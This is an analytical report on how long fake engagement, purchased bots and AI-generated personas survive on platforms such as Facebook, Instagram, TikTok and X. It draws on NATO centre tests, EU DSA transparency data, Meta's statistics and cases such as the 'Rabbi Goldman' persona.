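Fake engagement lasted much longer than the accounts that produced it. After four weeks, 43.41% of it remained on X, 56.20% on YouTube, 70.35% on VKontakte, 79.40% on Facebook and 84.03% on Instagram. All of it remained on Bluesky, although a week later the platform had removed 55% of the accounts. VKontakte removed nearly every bot but left most of the bots' likes and comments in place. A persona could therefore keep the engagement it bought after the platform has removed the sellers' bots.

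The report gives two figures for the share of engagement that survived on TikTok, 83.13% in the text and 68.13% in the table. The text groups TikTok with Instagram as the weaker performers, which fits only the higher figure, because the lower one would put TikTok ahead of VKontakte and Facebook. PPC Land also used the higher figure. The table is therefore more likely to be wrong, though nothing in the report confirms this. Either figure is an improvement on 2024, when 99.85% of the engagement survived.

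Facebook and Instagram were only about five points apart on this measure. They differed most in the test with paid ads, for which the team bought fake comments. After 72 hours, less than 1% of the comments ordered had got through on Facebook, while on Instagram the sellers had delivered 340% of the order. Sellers may over-deliver where they expect losses, so the 340% could partly reflect their habits, but the near-total failure on Facebook is hard to explain without some form of blocking.

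### AI-made posts and TikTok's reply

The centre also tested whether platforms treat AI-made posts differently. The team divided AI-made and manually made posts equally among its accounts and bought the same engagement for both. It then measured how much of it arrived within 72 hours, assuming that slow delivery means the platform is catching the bots.

AI-made posts received their engagement faster than manually made posts on X and Instagram, but more slowly on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte. The report infers that Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte are relatively better at catching automated, AI-generated manipulation. This reading is generous because, if the team spread its 126 posts evenly, each platform had about nine posts of each type, and a slow seller could produce the same pattern. The test also measured how quickly bots reached a post, not whether a platform removes an AI-made post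 or the account behind it.

The team asked the platforms for their views, and only TikTok replied. It described its policies, dedicated teams and machine-learning models, and said that it monitors the market where people resell accounts. As evidence of progress, it cited the centre's finding that TikTok now removes more fake engagement than before. The report includes no explanation from TikTok of why 96% of the bots were still there after five weeks.

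Later the team showed TikTok a sample of the manipulated posts. The fake engagement on those posts disappeared, but it stayed on the posts the team had not shared. This resembles the effect of a press enquiry, but because the team knew about every post, it could see that TikTok acted on the examples and did not use them to find the rest.

### From engagement bots to personas

All these results concern bots that like, share and comment for money. The centre's reports also contain some evidence on whether a persona's account lasts longer than a bot's.

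Bay and colleagues distinguish bots that cost a few cents, which sellers expect to lose fairly quickly, from elaborate accounts that cost several hundred dollars and often stay online for years. They defend testing with the cheap type because these bots leave an obvious trace, so a platform that misses them is unlikely to catch a more careful operator automatically. Platforms had objected that such small purchases fall below the thresholds of their systems. Bay and colleagues answer that operators have learned to spread their activity thinly to stay below those thresholds.

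The 2025 report includes an analysis by Cyabra, a company that sells software for detecting fake accounts. Cyabra compared fake accounts from 2018 to 2023 with ones from 2024 and 2025. The older accounts repeated themselves, used many hashtags and mostly interacted with one another. The newer ones post little and use AI to write comments that fit the conversation. They place these under posts by journalists and influencers, where real people will read them.

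After Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra judged 22% of 3,622 profiles in the ensuing discussion to be fake, or about 800. Many had AI-made pictures and Polish-sounding names, and looked like media professionals. These profiles are much closer to synthetic personas than the bots the centre bought are, and they lack the dense links to one another that make older kinds of bots easy to spot.

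Cyabra's findings suggest that removal rates for bots overstate how quickly platforms remove personas. This is plausible, but Cyabra didn't report how long any of the profiles it identified as fake stayed online. It identified them with its own system, and its analysts reviewed the results. The company also sells protection against the threat it describes.

Older research on Twitter supports it more directly. *Social Media Bot Policies* (Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which Twitter suspended most simple fake followers, while more than 95% of complex spambots stayed online.

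The ranking of platforms may also change with the type of account. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined 11,457 accounts, typically with thousands of followers, that sellers had advertised on online marketplaces. It found that 46.4% of the 2,023 Instagram accounts had become inactive, compared with 5.7% of the 649 Facebook accounts. TikTok removed 4% of the centre's bots, but 48% of the advertised TikTok accounts had become inactive.

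The reversal might mean that Instagram and TikTok are better at catching accounts that change hands than at catching bots. It might also arise because the study counted every missing account as a success for the platform, even though owners may have deleted or renamed some of them. Buyers may well rename accounts, so the Instagram figure could be much too high. The study gives the spread of creation dates for all the accounts but not the dates when the inactive ones went offline, so one can't calculate reliable half-lives from its percentages. Still, the reversal is a reason not to assume that Facebook's lead in the centre's test extends to personas.

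The accounts in the centre's experiment that most resembled personas were the 28 it ran itself. They published invented posts, and an automated system ran one AI-made character on all seven platforms without human help after setup. Two months after the start, Bluesky had removed all four accounts on its platform and X had removed two of four, both citing inauthentic behaviour. The report mentions no removals on the other five platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. Four accounts per platform are too few to estimate a removal rate, and these accounts had few real followers who might have reported them.

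Radivojevic and colleagues had run a smaller test in the summer of 2024, with one account on each of eight platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and Threads. A program posted text and images made with OpenAI's models, and the team looked for signs of enforcement from 10 June to 31 July. They concluded that all eight platforms failed to detect and prevent the operation. But one account per platform gives little information about how quickly a platform removes such accounts. Even if an account stayed online for all 51 days, that would rule out only half-lives shorter than about 12 days at the usual 95% level.

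In November 2024, Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran a much larger test on X, described in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026). To study what X recommends to different users, they gave AI agents invented identities and let them browse. According to the paper's summary, the team deployed all 1,120 planned accounts, but according to an appendix, it deployed only 826 because the others failed verification when the team created them.

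Here, 294 of the fake accounts (26%) failed at the start, a figure outsiders rarely learn. Some of these failures may have been technical faults rather than detection by X. Of the accounts that did start running, only 2.3%, or about 19, were active for three days or fewer, so checks at sign-up probably stopped far more accounts than X removed in the first days.

The median account was active for 12 days, and 9.7% lasted at least 21 days of a 24-day study. The median is close to the 14-day half-life of the centre's bots on X, but the two figures measure different things. The team created accounts at different times, so some had less time to be active, and temporary locks interrupted others. The paper doesn't give the number of accounts X suspended, which a survival curve would require.

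Changing an account's displayed age, gender or location made no detectable difference, and every group averaged between 12.8 and 13.4 active days. That fits Meta's claim that detection depends more on behavior than on how an account presents itself. However, the agents only read, liked and followed, and their profile pictures showed landscapes, so X had no posts or faces to judge them by, unlike with an invented nurse who posts every day.

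## Using official statistics on enforcement speed

Official statistics cover far more accounts than any journalist or research team can follow. Meta terminated about 43.7 million Instagram accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025, according to its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), but gave no opening or removal date for any of them. When platforms do publish times, they usually measure from when somebody outside the company complains, and by then a persona may have been posting for months.

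### Medians that start with a complaint

Most of these figures exist because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to report on how they moderate content. The largest platforms must report at least every six months, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Facebook and Instagram count as separate platforms, so Meta publishes a report on each. Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* lists a different series for smaller services, which covers Threads and Messenger.

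The reports give median times for authority orders, in which a court or agency in an EU country tells Meta to act against illegal content, and for notices, which anybody can submit to report content they believe is illegal. They give a separate median for notices from trusted flaggers. These organisations are approved by a national regulator, and Meta handles their notices through a dedicated channel.

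| Meta's median time to act | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Authority orders, April–September 2024 | 25.8 hours | 8.6 hours |
| Authority orders, January–June 2025 | 16.2 hours | 23.7 hours |
| Notices, January–June 2025 | 9.2 hours | 29.0 hours |
| Trusted flagger notices, January–June 2025 | 8.4 hours | 10.3 hours |

The 2024 medians come from PPC Land, and the 2025 ones from Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) and its Instagram counterpart. The first reports to use the EU's new common template came out in February 2026. The 2025 medians describe Meta's speed just before that change and may not hold today.

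All of these are response times, so they exclude the time before the order or notice. For notices, Meta also measures only the time to its first action. In Meta's example, if it deals with one of the two pieces of content in a notice in 24 hours and the other in seven days, it records 24 hours. If a user reported five posts by Clara, the invented nurse, in one notice and Meta removed one that afternoon, the recorded time would be a few hours, even if Clara's account and the other four posts stayed up for weeks.

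On each platform, only about a fifth of notices led Meta to remove or restrict anything. Meta's definition doesn't make clear whether a decision to leave content up counts as an action. If it does, the medians mostly reflect how quickly Meta rejects notices. Meta also doesn't publish how long the slower half of cases took.

The larger problem is that DSA notices concern illegal content. A fake nurse who posts mild opinions breaks Meta's identity rule but may not break any law, and a user who reports her under that rule is not sending a DSA notice. These figures may therefore include very few synthetic personas. The closest category is account impersonation, which made up 176 of the 1,965 orders authorities sent about Facebook and 42 of the 680 about Instagram. But many of those accounts probably posed as real people, and Meta gives only one median time for all types of order.

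### Why Facebook and Instagram changed places

In 2024 Instagram's median time to carry out authority orders was a third of Facebook's. By early 2025 Facebook's median was shorter. Meta may have reorganised its teams, but the order of the medians could also have reversed without either platform working faster or slower.

Facebook and Instagram can have different median times even if they are equally fast at each type of order, because the mix of orders can differ. Suppose both take 5 hours over a simple order and 40 hours over a complicated one. If 55% of Facebook's orders are simple and 45% of Instagram's are, Facebook's median is 5 hours and Instagram's is 40. The mix does differ between the two platforms. In the first half of 2025, fraud and scams made up 21% of the orders on Facebook and 3% on Instagram, while account access made up 11% on Facebook and 30% on Instagram. The number of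 orders had also more than doubled on each platform since the 2024 report.

The gap between the platforms is much smaller for notices from trusted flaggers, at 8.4 hours on Facebook and 10.3 on Instagram. The trusted flaggers' channel is barely faster than the ordinary one on Facebook but nearly three times as fast on Instagram, possibly because Instagram had a long queue of ordinary notices. If so, a persona reported by an ordinary user would probably have waited longer there than on Facebook.

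The evidence for a queue is thin, though. Meta counted only 401 trusted flagger notices for Facebook and 211 for Instagram. Most of Facebook's were about fraud, while half of Instagram's were about bullying or child exploitation, which Meta may treat as more urgent. Meta also left out 339 reports, more than a third of the total, because a technical fault kept it from identifying the platform. None of them led to a removal or restriction.

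### Delays in the EU's public database

The DSA also produces data on individual decisions. When a platform removes or restricts something, it has to send the affected user a statement of reasons explaining what it did and on what grounds. Platforms file an anonymised copy in the DSA Transparency Database, which the Commission opened to the public in September 2023.

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, examined all 353 million records that eight large social media platforms filed in the first 100 days. Each record states the type of restriction, whether the content was illegal or merely against the platform's terms, the category of violation and the type of content. It also shows whether software detected the violation or made the decision. Three dates then give two delays, both in days:

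application delay = date of the restriction − date the content was created

communication delay = date the platform filed the record − date of the restriction

The application delay is much closer to time to takedown than a DSA median is, because it starts when the content is posted and includes the time before anyone noticed it. If Clara published a post on 10 May and Meta removed it on 30 May, the application delay would be 20 days, regardless of who reported it or when.

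The communication delay is mostly a nuisance. In late 2023, Meta filed its records about a day after acting, while TikTok's average delay rose to as much as eight days. Using the filing date as the removal date would make TikTok look slower than it was.

### Timing an account suspension

In the first 100 days, 57% of Facebook's records and 56% of Instagram's concerned accounts, but an ambiguous start date makes it difficult to build a survival curve from them. The field is for the date the content was created, which for an account could be the day it opened, the day of its first post, or the day of the post that prompted the suspension. For Clara, these dates would give survival times of 149 days, 90 days and possibly zero.

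Unless a platform discloses which date it enters, readers can't tell what its account delays measure. Inconsistent dates would be most misleading when comparing two platforms. If Meta entered the date an account was opened on Facebook but the date of the latest violation on Instagram, Facebook would appear far slower even if Meta always suspended a persona's accounts on both platforms on the same day.

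The records also can't show that two accounts belonged to the same persona, because they contain no identifiers for the content concerned. Clara's Facebook and Instagram suspensions would be two unconnected rows among hundreds of millions. The DSA allows researchers vetted by a national regulator to request internal data from the largest platforms. A request for the opening date, first post and removal date of a sample of fake accounts would answer most of the questions the public database leaves open.

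### Eight platforms, very different delays

Trujillo and colleagues found that application delay differed greatly between platforms. The table gives the percentage of records in which the platform acted within each period after the content was created. A dash means they gave no figure in the text.

| Platform | Same day | Within 7 days | After more than 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 100 | 0 |
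| TikTok | 89 | – | – |
| LinkedIn | – | 89.8 | – |
| Instagram | – | 81.7 | – |
| Snapchat | – | 81.4 | 14.1 |
| Facebook | – | 72 | 21.5 |
| Pinterest | 17.5 | – | 70.8 |
| YouTube | – | – | 70.7 |

X's perfect score is the least believable number in the table. X reported that people detected and decided every case on the day the content appeared, without any help from software. It also labelled 99.8% of the content as synthetic media, although the violation it reported most often was pornography or sexualised content. Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, analysed 1.58 billion records from March to October 2024 and found the same pattern, with no delay in any of X's records and 99% of its recent decisions supposedly manual. They call this implausible because deepfakes are hard to identify by hand on that scale. X's records therefore can't be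 used to measure how long synthetic personas stay online.

Instagram acted faster than Facebook in Trujillo and colleagues' data, which matches the 2024 medians for authority orders. But Truong and colleagues, who used the same database for 2024, estimated that illegal posts stayed up almost three times as long on Instagram as on Facebook. The two results are compatible because Trujillo and colleagues pooled account suspensions with posts of every kind, and most violations in their data were of a platform's own terms. Someone could use official figures to argue that either platform was faster.

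Changes in what Meta files make comparisons over time even harder. Instagram filed about 8.1 million records in the first 100 days, or 81,000 a day. From March to October 2024 it filed 300.8 million, or about 1.2 million a day, fifteen times the earlier rate. Facebook's daily number rose by only about a third. Meta probably changed which actions it reported, though Instagram may instead have begun to enforce its rules far more often within a few months. If Meta did change its reporting, a change in Instagram's average delay between the two periods would be weak evidence of a change in its speed.

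Shahi and colleagues also found that Facebook consistently took certain actions one month after the content appeared. They suggest that Facebook reviews some content in batches or on a schedule. If it reviews some personas this way, their lifetimes would depend partly on when the reviews take place, as the lifetimes of Turkish bots depended on Twitter's purges. From late August 2024, the average delay rose on every platform except X and LinkedIn. Shahi and colleagues checked whether the platforms were catching up on posts from the European elections in June, and found evidence of this only on LinkedIn.

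### Records that can't be right

Shahi and colleagues found records from TikTok, Facebook, Snapchat and LinkedIn that date the platform's action before the content was created. TikTok filed more than 12,000 of them on 10 May 2024, about 0.1% of its records that day. The database accepted them, although a simple automatic check would have caught them. Even a small share of faulty records matters, because a researcher who filters the data down to a small group may keep most of the faulty records and few of the good ones.

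TikTok also suspended accounts en masse that day. Its only stated reason was that they fell outside the scope of its service. The faulty dates may come from that purge, which would suggest that the date field is poorly suited to accounts, but Shahi and colleagues did not test this.

A researcher can't easily separate records about fake accounts from the rest either. In late 2024, the average platform filed 41% of its records under the catch-all category "scope of platform service", which covers everything from age limits to nudity. Facebook and Instagram used it more often than they had a year earlier, and neither ever filled in any of the optional fields, where a platform can give more detail.

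The database and the companies' own reports don't always agree. Trujillo and colleagues found that Meta's 2023 reports described fully automated removals on a huge scale, while none of its database records listed a fully automated decision. The figures agree only if fully and partially automated decisions are counted together. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) develops this kind of comparison into a method for Instagram, checking whether each report is internally consistent and then whether the reports agree with the database. The same two checks are worth running on any delay taken from the database before using it.

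### A billion fake accounts without dates

Meta's best-known statistic on fake accounts covers Facebook and has no Instagram equivalent. In May 2026, Meta (2026) told a committee of the UK Parliament that it had acted against about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025. Its systems had found 99.9% of them before users reported them. The quarterly total ranged from 687 million in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.4 billion at the end of 2024.

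The 99.9% is what Meta calls the proactive rate, and people easily mistake it for a measure of speed:

proactive rate = accounts found before a user reported them / all accounts acted on

The proactive rate, the share of removed accounts that a platform found before any user reported them, doesn't measure how long those accounts stayed online. If one platform removes 1,000 fake accounts five minutes after they open and another removes 1,000 after 300 days, both have a proactive rate of 100% as long as no user reported any of them. A persona that fools every user can even raise the rate, because nobody reports it before the platform's software finds it. If the software never finds it, the persona isn't included in the calculation.

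Meta's rate is the share of removed fake accounts that it acted on before users reported them. Meta told the committee that this rate had stayed above 99% in every reporting period, even though the number of removals had halved and then risen again. A rate that stable can hardly reflect changes in how long fake accounts last. Even at 99.9%, the 1.1 billion removals in one three-month period included about 1.1 million accounts that users had reported first, and many of those could have been personas.

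Meta's statement that it often detects fake accounts within minutes of their creation is the closest thing to a speed figure. "Often" could mean 60% of the accounts or 99%, and Meta gives no median or distribution to clarify this.

Meta's figures do allow a rough estimate of the average lifetime, because Meta also estimates prevalence, the share of Facebook's users who are fake. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), which it submitted under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, puts this at about 4% of daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. If the number of fake accounts online stays roughly level, then:

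average lifetime = fake accounts online / fake accounts removed per day

Suppose Facebook has two billion users on a given day. At five percent, 100 million of them would be fake. Meta removed 1.1 billion fake accounts over the quarter's 92 days, about 12 million a day, so the average fake account would last a little over eight days.

The eight-day average is a poor guide to how long a persona lasts. The average could be eight days even if 99% of the accounts lasted only an hour, provided the other 1%, about 11 million accounts, lasted a little over two years on average. The estimate also depends on a guess at the number of users and leaves out dormant accounts, which don't count as daily users.

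Prevalence may also become harder to compare over time. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was starting to use AI tools to measure how common violating content is, and that its next reports would reflect this. If the change extends to fake accounts, a later rise or fall in their prevalence could come partly from the new method.

For Instagram, the closest substitute is the EU count of terminated accounts. Meta terminated 43.7 million in the first half of 2025, including 37.2 million under its heading for account integrity, more than 99% of them automatically. Meta doesn't say how many were fake. The count covers six months in the EU, while the Facebook total covers three months worldwide, so a ratio of the two would be meaningless. The only figure for WhatsApp is tens of millions of banned accounts a month, from Meta's *Our Policies Against Scams and Fraud*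 (2026).

Meta could publish more than it does. Its enforcement report for the first half of 2026 gives enforcement accuracy separately for each platform, about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram according to Meta, but doesn't give enforcement speed for either.

Even the period in which Meta removed a network can be uncertain. Meta told the UK committee that in the first half of 2026 it had disrupted the six influence networks described in its March 2026 threat report, but that report covers networks that Meta removed in the last quarter of 2025. A researcher who relied on Meta's statement to the committee would overestimate every network's lifetime by months.

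### TikTok and Snap

TikTok publishes the share of rule-breaking videos that it removed within 24 hours of posting, separately from its reports on influence operations. Most of Meta's figures don't count from posting. Because TikTok's figure includes the time before anyone complained, it measures speed better than a median time counted from a notice.

The 24-hour share is also limited because it counts only videos that TikTok eventually removed. Suppose users post 100 videos that break the rules, and TikTok removes 50 of them, 45 within a day. TikTok can report 90%, although only 45% of the offending videos came down that quickly. The proactive rate also leaves out videos that TikTok never removed.

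Quick removal of posts does not imply quick removal of accounts. In the EU database, TikTok acted on 89% of its cases on the day the content appeared, but about 99% of those cases concerned posts, videos and similar content, and barely 1% concerned accounts. In the NATO centre's test two years later, 96% of the purchased TikTok bots were still online after five weeks. A persona whose offending videos are removed within hours can still keep its profile, followers and harmless videos.

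Snap, the company that runs Snapchat, publishes a median turnaround time for the reports it receives. The count starts with the report, so the median measures response time, as Meta's medians for notices do. In the EU database, which counts from the day the content appeared, Snapchat took more than 30 days to act in 14.1% of cases. Anyone quoting Snap's EU figures should name the version, because Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced a first version published five weeks earlier.

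### Where each clock starts and stops

The last column of the table shows whether a reader can compare platforms that belong to the same company.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Separates platforms of one owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's DSA reports, authority orders | Meta receives the order | Meta carries it out | Yes, Facebook and Instagram |
| Meta's DSA reports, notices | Somebody submits the notice | Meta's first action, even on one post of several | Yes, Facebook and Instagram |
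| Meta's DSA reports, terminated accounts | No clock, only a six-month count | No clock | Mostly, but Meta combines the two platforms in some counts |
| DSA Transparency Database, posts | The content goes up | The platform applies the restriction | Yes, but without a way to link accounts |
| DSA Transparency Database, accounts | Unclear | The platform applies the restriction | Yes, but without a way to link accounts |
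| Meta's fake-account totals and proactive rate | No clock, only quarterly figures | No clock | No, Facebook only |
| TikTok's 24-hour share | The video goes up | TikTok removes the video | Covers TikTok only |
| Snap's median turnaround | Snap receives a report | Snap acts on the report | Covers Snapchat only |

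## Comparing one persona across platforms of one company

The EU database can't show that two accounts belong to the same persona, so anyone who wants to measure an enforcement gap has to find the pairs and watch them. The procedure has six steps:

1. Find the persona on both platforms, save copies of both profiles and record each account's permanent number.
2. Confirm that one operator runs both accounts.
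3. Record the date of the first post as the persona on each platform.
4. Report both accounts on the same day, through the same kind of channel and in the same words.
5. Check both accounts at fixed intervals until both are gone or a closing date set in advance arrives.
6. Report the difference in days, and the followers that the surviving account gained in the meantime.

A matching face is weak evidence that the same operator runs a persona's accounts on two platforms, because strangers copy successful videos. Links in both directions are better evidence, because an impostor can link to the original account but can't make the original link back. A shared payment page is also good evidence, though several sellers can use the same one.

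The start dates matter because operators often open their accounts at different times. If R is a removal date and S a start date, the difference in time to takedown is:

(R_Facebook − S_Facebook) − (R_Instagram − S_Instagram)

Suppose Clara, the invented nurse, starts posting on Instagram on 1 March and on Facebook on 1 April, and Meta removes both accounts on 30 May. Her Instagram account lasted 90 days and her Facebook account 59, but Facebook seems a month faster at removing her only because she started posting there later. A researcher should report both how long each account lasted and the gap between the removals, which here is zero.

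If the accounts are checked weekly, the measured gap between their removal dates can be wrong by up to a week in either direction. Each check should also record whether a platform has labeled the persona or stopped recommending it.

### Rabbi Goldman on Instagram and Facebook

"Rabbi Goldman" was an AI-generated man dressed as an Orthodox rabbi. His videos used antisemitic stereotypes about Jews and money to sell a $9 guide to getting rich. He had an Instagram account and a Facebook page, and press coverage gives dates for some of what happened to them.

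| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early March | The Instagram account grows from about 630,000 followers to nearly 1.25 million in two weeks |
| 25 March | A campaign group publishes a report naming the Instagram account, which has over 1.4 million followers |
| 26 March | The press covers the report, and the account is still online |
| 29 March | The Instagram account goes offline |
| Soon after | The Facebook page is still active, with about 180,000 followers |

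The report was Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Engineered Exposure* (2026), which collected 100 antisemitic posts that Instagram had recommended to the group's researchers over four days. It was published on Wednesday, 25 March, according to The Algemeiner's *Instagram Pushes Antisemitic Videos to Hundreds of Millions of Users, Report Finds* (2026). i24NEWS's *AI-generated antisemitic Rabbi racks up millions of followers with questionable financial advice* gives the time of the removal only as "Sunday night", but Jewish Insider's *Meta removes antisemitic AI account 'Rabbi Goldman' after backlash* places it on the weekend after the report, so the date was Sunday, 29 March.

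Instagram therefore took four days to act after the report was published. Meta may have had earlier warnings. *New report highlights fake AI rabbis spreading antisemitism on Instagram* (Cohen, 2026), which covered the report on 26 March, quotes a note that users had attached to one of the videos. They wrote that the rabbi was AI-generated and the account was a scam run from south India. Nobody has confirmed the location, but the note means Meta's own system was already displaying a warning.

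The time to takedown is less certain because no source gives the date of the account's first post. Rude Vulture's *An AI Rabbi Is Selling a $9 Guide On Getting Rich* takes its follower figures from Social Blade, which tracks account growth. By those figures, the account had about 630,000 followers in early March, so it lasted more than three weeks. The article also reports that the account gained over 1.1 million followers in 30 days, which suggests it was online by mid-February and lasted six weeks or more.

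Meta has not explained the removal. It didn't respond to Jewish Insider about the report, and later didn't answer several requests to say whether it had shut down or suspended the account. The best evidence that the operator didn't delete the account is a new account's biography, which said "old account got banned", though its reliability depends on who wrote it.

Nobody appears to have reported whether Facebook ever removed the page. i24NEWS said "the same page" was still active on Facebook, presumably within a week of the Instagram removal, since its story gives no date beyond "Sunday night". The Facebook page therefore outlasted the Instagram one by at least a few hours, with no known upper limit. In a survival analysis, it would be right-censored at that one sighting.

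Facebook may also have had less notice than Instagram. Combat Antisemitism Movement named the Instagram account but not the Facebook page, so Meta's Facebook staff may have heard of the page only when i24NEWS wrote about it, or not at all. Measuring both response times from 25 March would then be unfair to Facebook, though a company that removes whole networks might be expected to look for the other account itself.

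Followers gained during the gap are also unknown, because nobody published a second count for the Facebook page. Based on the early March figures, the Instagram account gained about 44,000 followers a day. In the four days after the report came out, the count went from over 1.4 million to over 1.5 million, but these figures are so rounded that the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to 200,000. When a Facebook page outlasts the persona's Instagram account, some of its new followers would be Instagram followers looking for the persona elsewhere, so the count should start on the day of the first removal.

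### Backup accounts and other rabbis

After Goldman's removal from Instagram, Jewish Insider found several new accounts there in his name, including two with 18,500 and 10,000 followers. One was labeled the only backup of the original. They had started posting within the previous two weeks, so the operator may have opened some before the original was removed, in case that happened. Those would not be recidivism, because the operator had not yet lost the original account.

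Goldman was also one of 12 AI-generated rabbis that Combat Antisemitism Movement had found on Instagram, with a combined 2.1 million followers. Many of the others were still active after Goldman's account went offline, including "Rabbi Rothstein", which had more than 57,000 followers and had posted over 100 videos since February.

The choice of unit changes which platform looks better. The table counts the followers that the personas could still reach just after 29 March:

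| Unit | Instagram | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman's original account or page | 0 | about 180,000 |
| Goldman, including the two backups | 28,500 | about 180,000 |
| All 12 rabbis, including the two backups | up to about 730,000 | at least 180,000 |

Instagram acted against Goldman's original account and Facebook didn't, but the persona was still on both platforms, so there is no end date on either and no gap in days to calculate. Instagram's action did cut his following there by about 98%, which a study that recorded only whether he was online would miss. If all 12 rabbis count as one operation, Instagram may have had the larger remaining audience. The Instagram figure in that row is a maximum, because some of the other 11 may be gone too. The Facebook figure is a minimum, because nobody has published a search for the others there.

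It is doubtful that the 12 belong to one operation. The strongest evidence connecting any of the rabbi accounts is an online shop. "Rabbi Stirberg" linked to it from both his YouTube channel and his TikTok profile, according to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *AI-Generated "Rabbi" Accounts on YouTube Disseminating Antisemitic Tropes* (2026). The group concludes that a single network was operating across TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. The shop is good evidence that one operator ran Stirberg on two services, but it is little evidence that the same operator ran Goldman or Rothstein.

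The group also points to shared scripts and visual templates. It found ten Goldman channels on YouTube and interprets them as a strategy for surviving removals, but ten imitators would produce the same pattern. People were being encouraged to imitate him. Rude Vulture describes a marketer who used Goldman's account to promote his own course on building AI influencers and guessed that the $9 guide had earned $4.5 million. The counter on the sales page showed just under 4,600 copies, which is about $41,000 at that price.

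Meta later removed other rabbi personas. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Fake AI ‘Rabbis’ Push Antisemitic Conspiracies to Millions Online* says the company took down more than 60 Instagram accounts in five languages after the group contacted it, and that such identities "quickly reappear". By May, the group had found more than 70 on Instagram, according to its *AI-Generated “Rabbi” Accounts on TikTok Disseminating Antisemitic Tropes* (2026), and its YouTube report raised the count to more than 80. The increase from 12 may reflect more accounts or more searching.

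AI-generated rabbis were still on Instagram in the autumn. In November, *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described a test by the Nexus Project, which studies antisemitism. The group opened a new Instagram account and searched for "synagogue". The top result was a video, with over a million views, of an AI-generated rabbi welcoming the Antichrist. Its operator may have been unrelated to Goldman's. If the whole genre is counted as one operation, Instagram had still not ended it more than seven months after removing Goldman.

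### Looking for other pairs

The other documented case within Meta is Emily Hart, an invented nurse whose Facebook account outlasted her Instagram profile. Instagram acted first in both cases, but in the NATO centre's test Facebook removed a larger share of the purchased bots (39%) than Instagram did (22%).

A third persona, "Yang Mun", was on both platforms, but no removal is on record. He was an AI-generated Chinese monk who sold a $49.99 "healing journey" and gained about 2.4 million followers across Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in roughly three months from October 2025, according to Rude Vulture. Some of his videos had small AI labels. He would have suited the six steps because his approximate start date is known and his accounts on several services were large enough to track easily.

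No published case appears to document a matched pair involving Threads or WhatsApp, or YouTube and Blogger. The closest is the Iranian network that extended some of its Instagram personas to Threads, but Meta's report leaves unclear what happened to the Threads profiles. WhatsApp is particularly difficult to study because much of a persona's activity there happens in private chats. For Google's services, researchers could start by checking whether any of the rabbis from the 63 YouTube channels in the Combat Antisemitism Movement report also had a blog.

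Campaign groups' larger tests don't fill the hole, because they leave Facebook out or merge it with Instagram:

- StopAntisemitism, a US non-profit, reported accounts to TikTok, Instagram and X for a year. TikTok removed 24 of 49 and Instagram 12 of 36, according to Tech Times UK's *TikTok Beats Instagram and X at Removing Reported Antisemitic Content* (2026).
- The Anti-Defamation League's test, in which Instagram left up 93% of the reported content according to Jewish Insider, concerned Instagram.
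- CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* followed 307 AI-made antisemitic posts and gives removal rates of 88.2% for TikTok and 67% for Meta, with no separate rate for Facebook. It also warns that posts often collect hundreds of thousands of views before removal, which the rates don't show.

### Gideon Smith and a shared notice

Meta and TikTok both removed "Gideon Smith", an AI-generated singer, after Combat Antisemitism Movement reported him to the two companies, according to JNS's *Meta, TikTok remove AI-generated account that released anti-Israel song*. Smith was presented as a right-leaning Midwesterner and built an audience with cheerful songs before releasing political ones about Gaza. He had about 155,000 followers on TikTok and 42,000 on Instagram. A Meta spokesman confirmed that the company had taken the account down.

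Smith's accounts had the same outcome on platforms of two rival companies, Meta and TikTok, while Goldman's had different outcomes, at least for a time, within Meta. The group's report included both of Smith's accounts but not Goldman's Facebook page, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that Meta coordinates better with TikTok than with itself. The JNS story also mentions no Facebook page for Smith, so we can't tell from it whether Meta would have removed one.

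The group's chief executive praised both companies for "acting swiftly", but JNS gives no dates for the report or Smith's removals, so one company could have taken much longer than the other. Smith also had more than 11,000 subscribers on Spotify, and JNS reports no action there.

"Rabbi Menachem Goldberg", an earlier persona, has a known launch date, unlike Smith and Goldman. He launched on 29 December and soon had about 100,000 followers on Instagram and TikTok, according to JNS's January story *Many appear duped by AI ‘rabbi’ with 100,000 social-media followers*. Both accounts appeared to be gone by the time JNS wrote about Smith. The two stories are months apart, so they don't show which account disappeared first, and the operator may have deleted them.

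### How many pairs a comparison needs

Goldman's case shows that Meta can remove a persona from Instagram without removing it from Facebook at the same time. Other evidence is needed to establish how often that happens, which platform usually acts first, and why. Even with Emily Hart's case added, the order of removal could easily be due to chance. If each platform were equally likely to act first, two pairs of accounts would show the same order half the time. It would take six pairs, all in the same order, to bring that chance below one in twenty.

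Real pairs won't all agree, so a useful study has to be bigger. Suppose a researcher reports every pair on the same day and checks after five weeks. Pairs where both accounts survive or both are gone don't help to rank the platforms on removals. What counts is b, the share of pairs in which only Facebook removed the persona, and c, the share in which only Instagram did. The number of pairs needed is roughly:

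n = (1.96 √(b + c) + 0.84 √(b + c − (b − c)²))² / (b − c)²

The constants give the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of finding one that isn't there. Nobody knows the removal rates for personas, so the table borrows the ones for purchased bots:

| Assumption | Both remove | Only Facebook (b) | Only Instagram (c) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platforms act independently | 9% | 30% | 13% | 117 |
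| A removal on one often goes with a removal on the other | 18% | 21% | 4% | 66 |

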